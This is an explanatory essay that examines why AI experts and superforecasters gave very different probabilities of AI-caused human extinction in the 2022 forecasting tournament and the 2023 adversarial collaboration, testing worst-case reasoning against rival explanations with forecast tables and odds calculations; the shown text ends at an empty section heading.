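# Why AI experts and superforecasters disagree about extinction, and whether worst-case reasoning explains it

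## The two groups, the gap between them, and what possibilism means

Several research groups have asked people to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will end humanity. The answers range from tiny fractions of one percent to a third or more, and they depend a good deal on who is answering. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated the likelihood of various global disasters and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with a measured record of very accurate predictions, gave 0.38%.

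Discussion did not close the gap. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and they still disagreed after eight weeks of argument.

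The experts may be reasoning from the worst case, giving an outcome a higher probability because they imagine how terrible it could be. Or they may have known things about AI that the superforecasters did not. Other possible explanations include different starting assumptions, the way the institute found its experts, and a habit among superforecasters of predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. Neither study set out to test for worst-case reasoning, so the evidence on it is indirect.

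### Superforecasters

The term "superforecaster" comes from the research of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and co-author of both studies. In the early 2010s he and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting competition sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world events, such as whether a leader would still hold office on a certain date, and the project scored them after that date. Each year it named roughly the top 2% superforecasters.

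A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. If the event happened, someone who gave it 90% scores 0.01, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.16. Luck may explain the difference on one question but mostly doesn't over a hundred, which is why the superforecaster label is taken seriously. People earn it by forecasting accurately, regardless of how much they know about the subject.

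But the record has limits that matter for a question about 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the organisers claimed accuracy for superforecasters only "over short time horizons", which a reader of the full report gave as zero to two years. The tournament's longest questions extended 78 years ahead. Most of the record also concerns politics and economics, where a forecaster can usually find similar earlier cases and start from how often each outcome occurred. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on what skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. None of this shows that the skill disappears over long spans. Patience with evidence and a feel for small probabilities may well carry over, but nobody has yet been able to check.

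A smaller doubt is how strictly the organisers applied the label. At least one participant wrote afterwards, in an online comment, that they were not a superforecaster but that the organisers had apparently counted them as one. The account is unverified, and one misclassified person would barely change the median of a group of about 80.

### Domain experts

In these studies, a domain expert is someone the organisers recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk (AI, biology, nuclear war or climate) rather than for a forecasting record. Two analysts sorted the tournament's applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The 3% figure is the median estimate from 29 AI experts.

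Those 29 experts may have included few engineers from the leading laboratories. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and who worried about AI more than most of the others, wrote an essay about it that the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He thought the organisers had chosen experts for having "some sort of respectable publication" on catastrophic risk, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI. He dealt with only a small part of the group of 169 participants, so he may have missed such people. Still, the label "expert" covers both people who know the literature on how AI might go wrong and people who know how to build it, which are different kinds of knowledge.

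The experts were also volunteers, and the Forecasting Research Institute cautioned against treating them as representative of their fields. It reported that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it rank AI among the gravest dangers. Recruiting the AI experts differently might have produced a different median.

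For its 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute picked participants for their opinions this time. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a "concerned" group of eleven domain experts and a "sceptical" group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. An adversarial collaboration is a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Because of how the participants were picked, we can infer little from the two groups about what experts or superforecasters in general believe.

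### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who speak loosely about AI "ending the world" may have quite different events in mind. The two studies used three definitions.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2022 tournament |
| Extinction | The human population falls below 5,000 | 2022 tournament |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity dies out, or collapses for at least a million years | 2023 collaboration |

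Even the mildest of these is extreme. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death may each have killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades, so neither would clearly count as a catastrophe under the five-year rule. Extinction is even harder to bring about. A war or plague that emptied every city would leave people on remote islands and in isolated forests, and if 5,000 people survived, it would not count as extinction.

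In the collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute counted an event as an existential catastrophe if humanity went extinct or if an "unrecoverable collapse" began before 2100. Such a collapse meant a million uninterrupted years with either world output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars (about a hundredth of the 2022 level) or a population below one million. A disaster that left 4,000 people alive, whose descendants then rebuilt, would count as extinction in the tournament but not as an existential catastrophe in the collaboration. A future in which everybody lives comfortably but AI systems permanently hold all the power falls outside all three definitions, although the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, could include it.

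For this reason, figures under different definitions cannot be compared directly. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction, which is consistent because catastrophe is the broader event. By the end of the collaboration, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe was 20%. The gap between that 20% and the tournament's 3% doesn't show that experts had grown more alarmed, because the two figures come from different people and concern different events. The sceptics' final figure was 0.12%, lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%, even though the collaboration's definition is wider in most respects. Widening an event cannot make it less likely, so the lower figure most plausibly reflects the choice of people.

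### Possibilism as Lee Clarke meant it

Possibilism, in the sense used here, goes back to Lee Clarke, a Rutgers University sociologist who studies disasters. The word also has unrelated uses in metaphysics and ethics. Clarke's *Worst Cases* (2005) contrasts two ways of thinking about danger. Probabilistic thinking starts from how likely an event is, and by that standard it is irrational to worry about plane crashes or reactor meltdowns. Worst-case thinking, which Clarke also calls possibilistic, starts from the consequences, such as how many people might die if a chemical plant explodes or what happens if the power grid goes down for six months. Clarke objected that modern societies have come to treat probabilistic thinking as the only rational kind.

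Clarke wanted people to keep using probabilities. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, which his publisher put out with the book, he spoke of using possibilistic thinking "to balance probabilistic thinking" and gave the example of air travel. Passengers board because they know that the chance of a crash is extremely low, but they also know what happens if something goes badly wrong at thirty thousand feet. Clarke thinks it reasonable to keep both facts in mind. In the book, he grants that we need probabilistic thinking but warns against focusing on it so much that we forget the possibilities. He also spends part of a chapter on how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one.

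Three years later, Clarke (2008) gave the idea a more technical footing in an article, *Possibilistic Thinking*. He argued that large disasters do not supply a meaningful distribution of events. Car accidents are so numerous and so similar from year to year that an analyst can predict next year's toll from the record with some confidence. Great disasters are few and each differs from the last, so probabilities based on the record are least reliable for the events with the highest stakes. Clarke therefore proposed possibilistic thinking as a complement to probabilistic thinking, one that highlights consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood of occurrence", and suggested tools to discipline it. Some philosophers go further and defend reasoning from possibilities alone where no probability has decent support.

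Clarke's best example is New Orleans. *Worst Cases*, which he finished before Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005, included a scenario in which it floods. In the interview he blamed officials for a failure of imagination. The criticism is fair, but the example supports possibilism less than it first seems to. Clarke himself calls the flood predictable and says that engineers knew how to prevent it. Hurricanes strike that coast often, so officials who acted on ordinary probabilistic reasoning would have had the same warning.

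### Possibilism as a charge

Other writers use the word as a criticism. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), the sociologist Frank Furedi argued that Western societies had drifted from asking what is probable to asking what is possible, and that this makes threats look larger than they are. His account is roughly that people lose confidence that anyone can know the future, so calculating probabilities seems pointless and they speculate instead. But the answer to "what can possibly go wrong?" is always "everything", and Furedi says people soon treat what could go wrong as though it were likely to. Because the imagined harm is enormous, waiting for evidence then looks reckless.

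Furedi quotes Clarke, a self-declared advocate of this way of thinking, as saying that risks look safe if we imagine the future in terms of probabilities, while "horrendous scenarios appear" if we imagine it in terms of possibilities. Furedi replies that the first claim is inaccurate. Probabilities can also be alarming, depending on what they are.

Furedi discusses two cases, the run-up to the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the millennium bug. Before the invasion, American officials argued that they could not wait for final proof of a threat that might arrive as a mushroom cloud. The millennium bug was the fear that computers would misread the year 2000 as 1900. Consultants, politicians and preachers predicted famine, depression and social collapse, and governments and firms spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Furedi thinks the main accomplishment was to turn a technical problem into an apocalyptic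 one. The more lurid predictions deserve that criticism. But the quiet New Year that followed is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems, because much of the money went on repairing software, and successful repairs would also have led to a quiet New Year.

Clarke and Furedi are to some extent discussing different things, so both could be right. Clarke recommends deliberately thinking about worst cases while keeping track of how likely they are, whereas Furedi describes what happens to people who lose track of that. The charge against the AI experts is that they have lost track of it, as Furedi describes.

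### Believing the worst and preparing for it

Both authors conflate taking precautions against a disaster with thinking it more likely, and separating the two helps make that charge precise. Suppose a homeowner puts the chance of a ruinous fire this year at 1 in 1,000. Rebuilding would cost £300,000, so her expected loss is £300 (£300,000 × 1/1,000). The insurer asks for £400. She pays because she can easily afford the £400 but could not recover from losing the house. Her estimate of the chance of fire is still 1 in 1,000. Her neighbour, who owns an identical house, has just watched a film about a street burning down. He now puts his own chance of a fire this year at 1 in 20, although he has learned nothing new about his house.

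The homeowner applies worst-case reasoning to her decision, accepting that the probability is low but acting because of what is at stake. The neighbour applies it to belief, letting the vividness or gravity of an outcome raise the probability assigned to it. Clarke's airline passengers are like the homeowner, since they know that the plane will almost certainly land. Furedi's cases include both kinds of reasoning. The claim that a government cannot wait for final proof is about when to act, while treating the possible as likely is a mistake about the facts.

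A forecasting tournament asks only for the probability. Ask the homeowner and she says 1 in 1,000, however much insurance she has bought. Only the neighbour's kind of reasoning makes an honest answer too high. (A forecaster might also name a large number on purpose, to frighten others into acting, but that would be exaggeration and not a mistake in belief.)

Sceptics in the 2023 collaboration gave low estimates of the risk but still took it seriously. One told the Forecasting Research Institute that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both were far too high. So the eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38% cannot come only from experts caring more about extinction. Worst-case reasoning could explain the gap only if that concern changed what they believed.

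## What each explanation predicts

Neither study set out to test for possibilism. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-term accuracy goes with particular long-term forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' report on the 2023 collaboration, examined four hypotheses about the disagreement, none of which concerned worst-case reasoning. The two sides might not have engaged with or understood each other's arguments, they might have expected different things of AI by 2030, they might have expected different things of it in the longer run, or they might have had different worldviews that reached beyond AI.

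To use the studies as evidence on worst-case reasoning, we therefore have to work out what such reasoning would lead people to do, and whether anything else would lead them to do the same. The table gives five explanations of the gap, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Would discussion close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case reasoning in belief | Experts give high estimates for every dreadful outcome, move little when evidence arrives, argue that nobody can rule the outcome out, and give lower answers when the format makes tiny odds easy to state | No |
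| Missing information | The gap shrinks when people share facts and arguments, experts score better on resolved questions, and superforecasters move as events inform them | Yes, if the knowledge is easy to pass on |
| Different starting assumptions | Each side can state the other's case and still disagrees | Not by much |
| Selection and social ties | Experts were worried before they became experts, and people's beliefs follow those of their peers | No |
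| Bias among superforecasters | Superforecasters habitually expect little change, and their misses fall mostly in one direction | No |

### Worst-case reasoning in belief

If people overestimate the chance of extinction by AI because it would be terrible, they should overestimate the danger from plagues and asteroids too. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, found a hint of this in the tournament. The third of participants who worried most about AI also gave natural disasters such as asteroid impacts a much higher chance of killing a tenth of humanity. It is hard to see why a person's view of AI should affect their view of asteroids. Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that also funded the collaboration, concluded that the experts were probably too pessimistic in general.

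But a generally pessimistic person may also overrate events that people dread much less than extinction, such as recessions and train delays. To tell pessimism from dread, we would need the same people's forecasts of mildly bad events. If they overrate those just as much, the gravity of the outcome is not what raises their estimates. Neither general pessimism nor a general habit of dread explains why the gap between experts and superforecasters was much wider for AI than for other risks.

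We can also look at the reasons people give. "Nobody can rule it out" is a reason to put the probability above zero, but it doesn't justify choosing 3% over 0.003%. An expert who says that AI systems are hard to control and that companies have incentives to hurry is making claims about likelihood, and evidence can count for or against them.

One sceptic in the collaboration, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, came close to accusing the concerned participants of possibilism. Blake thought they found catastrophic futures far easier to imagine than benign ones, and that this "bias towards catastrophe" distorted their forecasts. A concerned participant could reply that Blake finds catastrophe too hard to imagine. The reasons both sides wrote down are better evidence than either accusation.

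Changing the answer format is another way to test the explanations. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may answer 1% when asked for a percentage, because it is the smallest whole number above zero, but write a million when asked to fill in "one in ___". If an expert says 3% to express little more than "possible and terrible", the estimate should fall sharply when the format changes, whereas an estimate worked out step by step should stay roughly the same. A fall would not prove that dread had raised the original estimate, because people who are merely unused to small probabilities would also give lower answers.

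### Missing information

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope behind the 2022 event was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead both groups to converge on good forecasts. If the experts gave higher figures because they knew more, sharing that knowledge should have raised the superforecasters' figures. Clancy grants that experts may start with an advantage because they know of routes to catastrophe that others have not considered, but he points out that the forecasts he compares came after the two groups had exchanged arguments.

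Some knowledge is hard to pass on. An engineer who has spent years training AI systems may have a sense of how quickly they improve that she cannot convey in a forum post. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly say that there may be a level of understanding deeper than the ability to summarise an argument. A failure to persuade is therefore evidence against the missing-information explanation, but does not rule it out.

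Forecasting scores avoid this difficulty, because an expert who knows more should forecast better even if she can't explain why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. This comparison is a fair test of knowledge about the near future but a weaker test of knowledge about extinction, since someone could understand how an AI system might acquire dangerous goals without knowing when one will pass a particular exam.

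Another test is how forecasts change over time. If the experts saw earlier than others where AI was heading, superforecasters' estimates should move towards theirs as the same developments become public. But superforecasters may know more about how often people predict upheavals that never come, in which case the experts' estimates should move towards theirs.

### How much information the gap would require

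We can calculate how strong the experts' extra evidence would have to be by comparing the two groups' odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The experts' 3% is odds of 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 to 262. The experts' odds are about 8 times the superforecasters' (262 ÷ 32). In the collaboration, the concerned group's final median of 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and the sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 to 832, so the concerned group's odds are about 208 times the sceptics'.

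Bayes' rule tells us how evidence should change odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if AI will cause extinction, divided by the probability of seeing it if AI will not. Suppose an expert and a superforecaster start with the same odds, would read any piece of evidence the same way, and differ only in that the expert has seen more evidence. For the expert to end up with odds 8 times as high, the extra evidence must have a likelihood ratio of about 8.

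That is strong evidence, but people do come across evidence like it. A warning sign would qualify if it had an 80% chance of appearing in a world where AI later causes extinction and a 10% chance in a world where it doesn't. Three weaker signs, each twice as likely in the first kind of world, would together be as strong (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). They would have to be independent, so three papers that repeat the same argument would count for little more than one.

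A likelihood ratio of 208 requires much stronger evidence. Even a sign that was certain to appear before extinction would have to appear in fewer than 1 in 200 of the worlds where extinction never happens. Alternatively, the concerned group would need nearly eight independent signs of the weaker sort, and the sceptics would have to be unaware of each one or ignore it, even after eight weeks of discussion. Missing information could plausibly explain all of the tournament's gap, but it is hard to believe that it explains all of the collaboration's.

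Some of that larger gap comes from recruitment. The institute looked for sceptics who had put the probability of extinction below 1% and concerned participants whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Those two cut-offs already differ by a factor of 11 in odds.

All of these factors are only a guide, because they are based on group medians, whereas Bayes' rule describes how one person should revise a belief. The concerned group's final forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55%, and the sceptics' from 0.0001% to 2%. Across the two groups, the odds of the closest pair differ by a factor of only 1.2, and those of the most distant pair by about 1.2 million. Using the groups' averages (23.8% and 0.46%) instead of their medians gives a factor of about 68 instead of 208. We also don't know whether any two participants started with the same odds.

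### Different starting assumptions

Before looking at evidence about AI in particular, a forecaster needs a starting probability, which usually comes from past cases. The choice of cases makes a large difference. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction by 2100 look very unlikely. The concerned group thought more about the many large mammal species that died out on most continents after humans arrived, which makes humanity's prospects look poor once something more intelligent exists.

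Suppose a sceptic starts at 1 in 1,000 and a concerned forecaster at 1 in 10. Their odds, 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, differ by a factor of 111. Both then read about the same experiment and agree that its result is twice as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, so each doubles their odds. The sceptic moves from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the concerned forecaster from 10% to about 18%. Although they agree about the evidence, their odds still differ by a factor of 111, and they are further apart in percentage points than before.

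Two people with different starting assumptions can understand each other perfectly and still disagree. In the collaboration, each side could mostly summarise the other's arguments, as this explanation predicts. Enough shared evidence would eventually bring their views together. For ordinary forecasts, that evidence comes from watching similar events repeatedly, which nobody can do with human extinction.

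To distinguish different starting beliefs from a dispute about facts, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest asking each side to assume that a specific development has happened, such as AI learning to improve its own code. If the two sides differ only over whether it will happen, they should then agree about the risk. If they started with different beliefs, most of the gap should remain. The questions participants wrote to find cruxes allow this check.

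A starting assumption is harder to distinguish from worst-case reasoning, because dread may be what makes the grimmer set of past cases seem the right one. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration proposed a useful test: whether its members also trust such arguments on other subjects. If they do, that is a general outlook, which might be right or wrong, but if they trust them only on AI risk, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested a more innocent reason for the long arguments, which is that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why this time will be different, and that explanation tends to be long.

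### Selection and social ties

Clancy finds it plausible that people who are already too pessimistic about catastrophe are more likely to study it and become experts. Their high estimates would then come before their expertise, and years of study would add detail to a worry they already had.

To check this, we could ask experts when they began to worry. Answers from people who went into AI for other reasons, such as building products, would be especially useful. If they learned just as much about the technology and still give low estimates, selection probably explains much of the disagreement. If they began unconcerned and grew more worried as they learned, that would support the missing-information explanation. Neither study followed people from before they became experts.

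Selection can explain why a group believes something without showing that the belief is false. A doctor who chose cardiology because her father died of a heart attack may still give the best available estimate of a patient's risk.

Social ties could keep people from abandoning a belief. If they do, people should be more willing to change their minds when members of their own side do so than when members of the other side do. Both groups in the collaboration expected to behave this way, but Rosenberg and colleagues point out two possible reasons. People may want to agree with their friends, or they may infer that a colleague whose judgement they trust has probably seen new evidence if she changes her mind. The team thinks the second reason is more likely but could not distinguish between them. Superforecasters have peers too, so neither reason applies only to the experts.

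### Bias among superforecasters

The lower figure may be the mistaken one. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the sceptics in the collaboration tended to see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while the concerned experts expected more abrupt shifts. The sceptics' view could simply be a different starting assumption, but it is a bias if it repeatedly leads superforecasters to predict events later than they happen, and seldom earlier.

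Clancy doubts that such a bias would survive. He sees no reason why overly optimistic people should do well in forecasting tournaments, and he notes that superforecasters find out when their optimism has misled them. Domain experts do not necessarily get that correction for their pessimism. This argument is good where forecasts are often wrong, but the correction is very weak for rare events.

If a large set of questions covers dramatic events that each have a true chance of 5%, a forecaster who always says 5% can expect an average squared-error score of 0.0475, where lower is better. One who always says 2% can expect 0.0484. The second forecaster underestimates the chance of these events by more than half, but scores worse by less than a thousandth of a point per question, a difference that luck could easily hide over a few dozen questions. Someone with this habit could still become a superforecaster.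 A pessimist who always says 8% would also expect 0.0484, so ordinary scoring would do little to reveal mild worst-case reasoning either.

For this reason, the direction of the misses is better evidence of bias than the overall score is. But if AI improves faster than people expected, superforecasters may be wrong on ten AI questions in the same direction, and those ten misses are closer to one mistake than to ten. And if the experts also expected too little progress, superforecasters aren't the only ones with the bias.

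### Why a failure to persuade settles so little

Neither the experts nor the superforecasters changed their estimates much. Four of the five explanations predict this, so the experts' refusal to budge is weak evidence that fear drove their estimates. Argument may not change an estimate that rests on dread. It also leaves most of the gap in place when people start from different assumptions or take their cue from different colleagues. And if superforecasters are biased against dramatic change, good arguments from the experts will not move them far.

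An example with invented numbers shows how little we learn from the stalemate. Suppose exactly one of the five explanations is true, and we start by giving each a 20% chance. Suppose also that persuasion would fail 90% of the time under any of the four that predict a stalemate, and 30% of the time if the problem were missing information. Once we learn that persuasion failed, the chance of missing information drops from 20% to about 8%, while the chance of each of the other four, including worst-case reasoning, rises to about 23%. The failure is evidence against missing information, but it doesn't help us choose between worst-case reasoning and the other three.

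Adversarial collaborations also often end in stalemate when the subject isn't frightening. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. The projects usually led to a better understanding of the problem but no clear winner. The sample included only scholars who had finished a collaboration, so it may make the method look better than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute has itself asked whether a similar project on another divisive topic would turn out the same way. Without that comparison, we cannot say that the deadlock over AI was unusual.

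Another commenter on the institute's summary went further, writing that when a long argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a powerful sign that the argument is not good enough. This has some force, but it assumes that superforecasters are good judges of arguments about unprecedented change, which is the point in dispute if they are biased. Even if the concerned experts are wrong, dread may not be the reason, since they could have chosen a poor set of past cases.

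To show that worst-case reasoning explains the disagreement, we would need an observation that it makes more likely than the rival explanations do. Researchers could look for one by giving two groups the same evidence about how likely an accident is, telling only one group how many people it would kill, and asking both for a probability. If the group that knew the death toll gave higher figures, the stakes would have affected how likely its members thought the accident was. Neither the tournament nor the collaboration included such a comparison.

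## The 2022 tournament: incentivised forecasts and an attempt at persuasion

Participants in the 2022 tournament could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others. One recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tetlock's research team wanted to pair superforecasters with experts on AI, biology, climate and nuclear war, and asked anyone interested to fill in a form about their views on existential risk.

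The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts swap the two numbers, including a post about the AI results that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. But the table in that post shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so more than 80 must have taken part.

Clancy describes four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts. Finally, they showed everyone the other groups' forecasts and discussions. Participants could revise their forecasts after each round of discussion. The tournament had 59 questions, with dates from 2024 to 2100, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it.

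### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

For questions about 2024 and 2030, the organisers could wait for the answer and then pay the most accurate forecasters. They couldn't do this for extinction by 2100, because nobody will know the answer for decades, and if humanity does go extinct, nobody will be left to pay. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and nearer events that can stand in for the distant outcome are hard to find.

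For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, and those whose predictions came closest got the highest scores. Suppose you think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, but you expect the median superforecaster to say 0.5%. The actual median was 0.38%, so you would score well on that prediction whether or not AI causes extinction. The institute calls the ability to predict others' forecasts intersubjective accuracy, and it offered bonuses to people who had it and also wrote persuasive explanations.

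The hope was that people could predict others' answers only by understanding their arguments. Hadshar mentions evidence that people who score well this way also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds over 78 years. Your own estimate of 10% would not have lowered your score, so if dread had pushed that estimate up, the prize gave you little reason to bring it down.

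Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considered whether bad incentives could explain the results and decided they couldn't. Most of the money rewarded other things, and the probabilities were so small that nobody had much to gain by adjusting them. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 3% will have a squared error of 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38% an error of about 0.00001, so survival would be little evidence of which forecast was right.

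### The AI forecasts

These are the median forecasts that Hadshar reports, with the ratio between the two groups added.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Ratio | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
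| | Ratio | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

The experts' forecasts for 2030 are evidence against the crudest charge of possibilism, that they said 3% for 2100 merely to express that extinction is possible and terrible. Extinction would be just as terrible in 2030, and nobody can strictly rule it out by then either, so experts reasoning this way should have given a similar figure for both dates. Instead, the median expert said 0.02% for 2030. The estimate rises 150-fold between the two dates, presumably because the experts expected AI to become far more capable. These figures don't rule out a subtler version of the charge, in which dread inflates an estimate that otherwise rises sensibly with time.

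The gap also narrows for later dates. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the AGI assumption, six times with it, and a little over twice when the date was also moved to 2200. Fewer than 25 AI experts answered, and the survey did not define extinction in detail. But the answers suggest that a good part of the disagreement is about timing, which different starting assumptions would explain better than dread would.

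The institute also asked people how they would divide money and effort among the various risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the time of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when, after the tournament, they had to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they favoured AI for the extra resources because they thought it was underfunded. Another reason may be that AI was the most likely cause of extinction in their own forecasts, even though they thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%). Either way, superforecasters gave AI priority for extra funding while putting the chance of extinction from AI below half a percent, which could be worst-case reasoning in how they made decisions.

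### Comparing AI with other risks

Nuclear experts were as far above the superforecasters on nuclear war as AI experts were on AI. There is no obvious reason for this if the AI experts gave higher figures because they knew something about AI. The next table compares superforecasters with specialists in each risk, except in the last two rows, which compare them with experts in general. The pathogen figures come from Clancy, the totals from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, and the nuclear experts' figure from a comment on that announcement by a reader of the full report.

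| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.62% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |

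Experts gave higher probabilities of extinction than superforecasters did, by 2.6 percentage points for AI and 0.5 points for nuclear war. As a ratio, the gap is almost the same for both. The ratio is the better measure here, because evidence multiplies a person's odds. So AI experts were not unusual in putting the risk about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Perhaps both sets of experts had about the same amount of knowledge that they couldn't pass on. It seems likelier that something common explains part of both gaps, such as pessimism among people who study disasters or excessive calm among superforecasters.

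The disagreement over biology looks milder in the table only because those questions concern the death of 1% of humanity rather than extinction. Clancy used the tournament's answers to derive the yearly risk of extinction from engineered pathogens once dangerous biotechnology becomes widely available. The risk implied by the experts' forecasts is 143 times the risk implied by the superforecasters'. Nobody in the tournament gave these figures directly, but a gap that large suggests that the disagreement over AI is not unusual.

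The gap between experts and superforecasters therefore tends to widen as the outcome gets worse. We would expect this if the gravity of an outcome raised the experts' estimates. But worse outcomes are also less likely, and people may disagree more, in proportion, about very small probabilities. The AI forecasts help to separate these two explanations, because extinction is equally grave at every date. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' is 7.9 for extinction by 2100 and 200 for extinction by 2030, where the probabilities are much smaller. Small probabilities can apparently produce very large ratios even when the outcome is no worse, so the widening gap is weak evidence that dread raised the experts' estimates.

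Alexander adds that the two groups gave similar answers wherever they had a clear record, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. He estimates that history alone would suggest about a 20% chance of a very deadly natural pandemic by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he finds both reasonable because medicine has improved. The experts went well below the historical rate when they had one to start from, so they did not inflate every frightening outcome.

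### Pessimism about asteroids

Participants who gave higher odds of an AI catastrophe also tended to give higher odds of pandemics and nuclear disasters. Some of this makes sense, because AI could help somebody design a virus. That does not explain the similar pattern for asteroids and other natural disasters, which Clancy found and calls "correlated pessimism". The third of participants most worried about AI gave such disasters a 0.14% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%.

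Knowing more about AI cannot explain a 14-fold difference over asteroids. But the question was about deaths, and the number of people who die after a huge volcanic eruption depends on food reserves and on whether governments cooperate. Someone who thinks societies break down easily will expect more deaths from both a volcano and AI. Karger, the institute's research director, offered this as a possible reason for the correlations in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Some people may also be reluctant to write down very small numbers on any subject. And the thirds sort people by how much they worried about AI, so each may contain both experts and superforecasters. The pattern is evidence that something other than knowledge of AI affected the forecasts, but it could be dread, a view about how fragile the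 world is, or a reluctance to give very small numbers.

Clancy also looked for older cases in which experts' fears could be checked against what happened. For a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Adding up their probabilities gives 1.23 expected attacks at the low end of their ranges, 2.75 in the middle and 5.4 at the top. Apparently there was one. This is only weak evidence of overestimation, because if attacks occur independently and 2.75 was the right number to expect, there was still about a 24% chance of seeing one or none. Given this and the tournament's results, Clancy puts the chance that the superforecasters rather than the experts are right about biological risk at roughly 3 in 4.

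### Those who predicted others best

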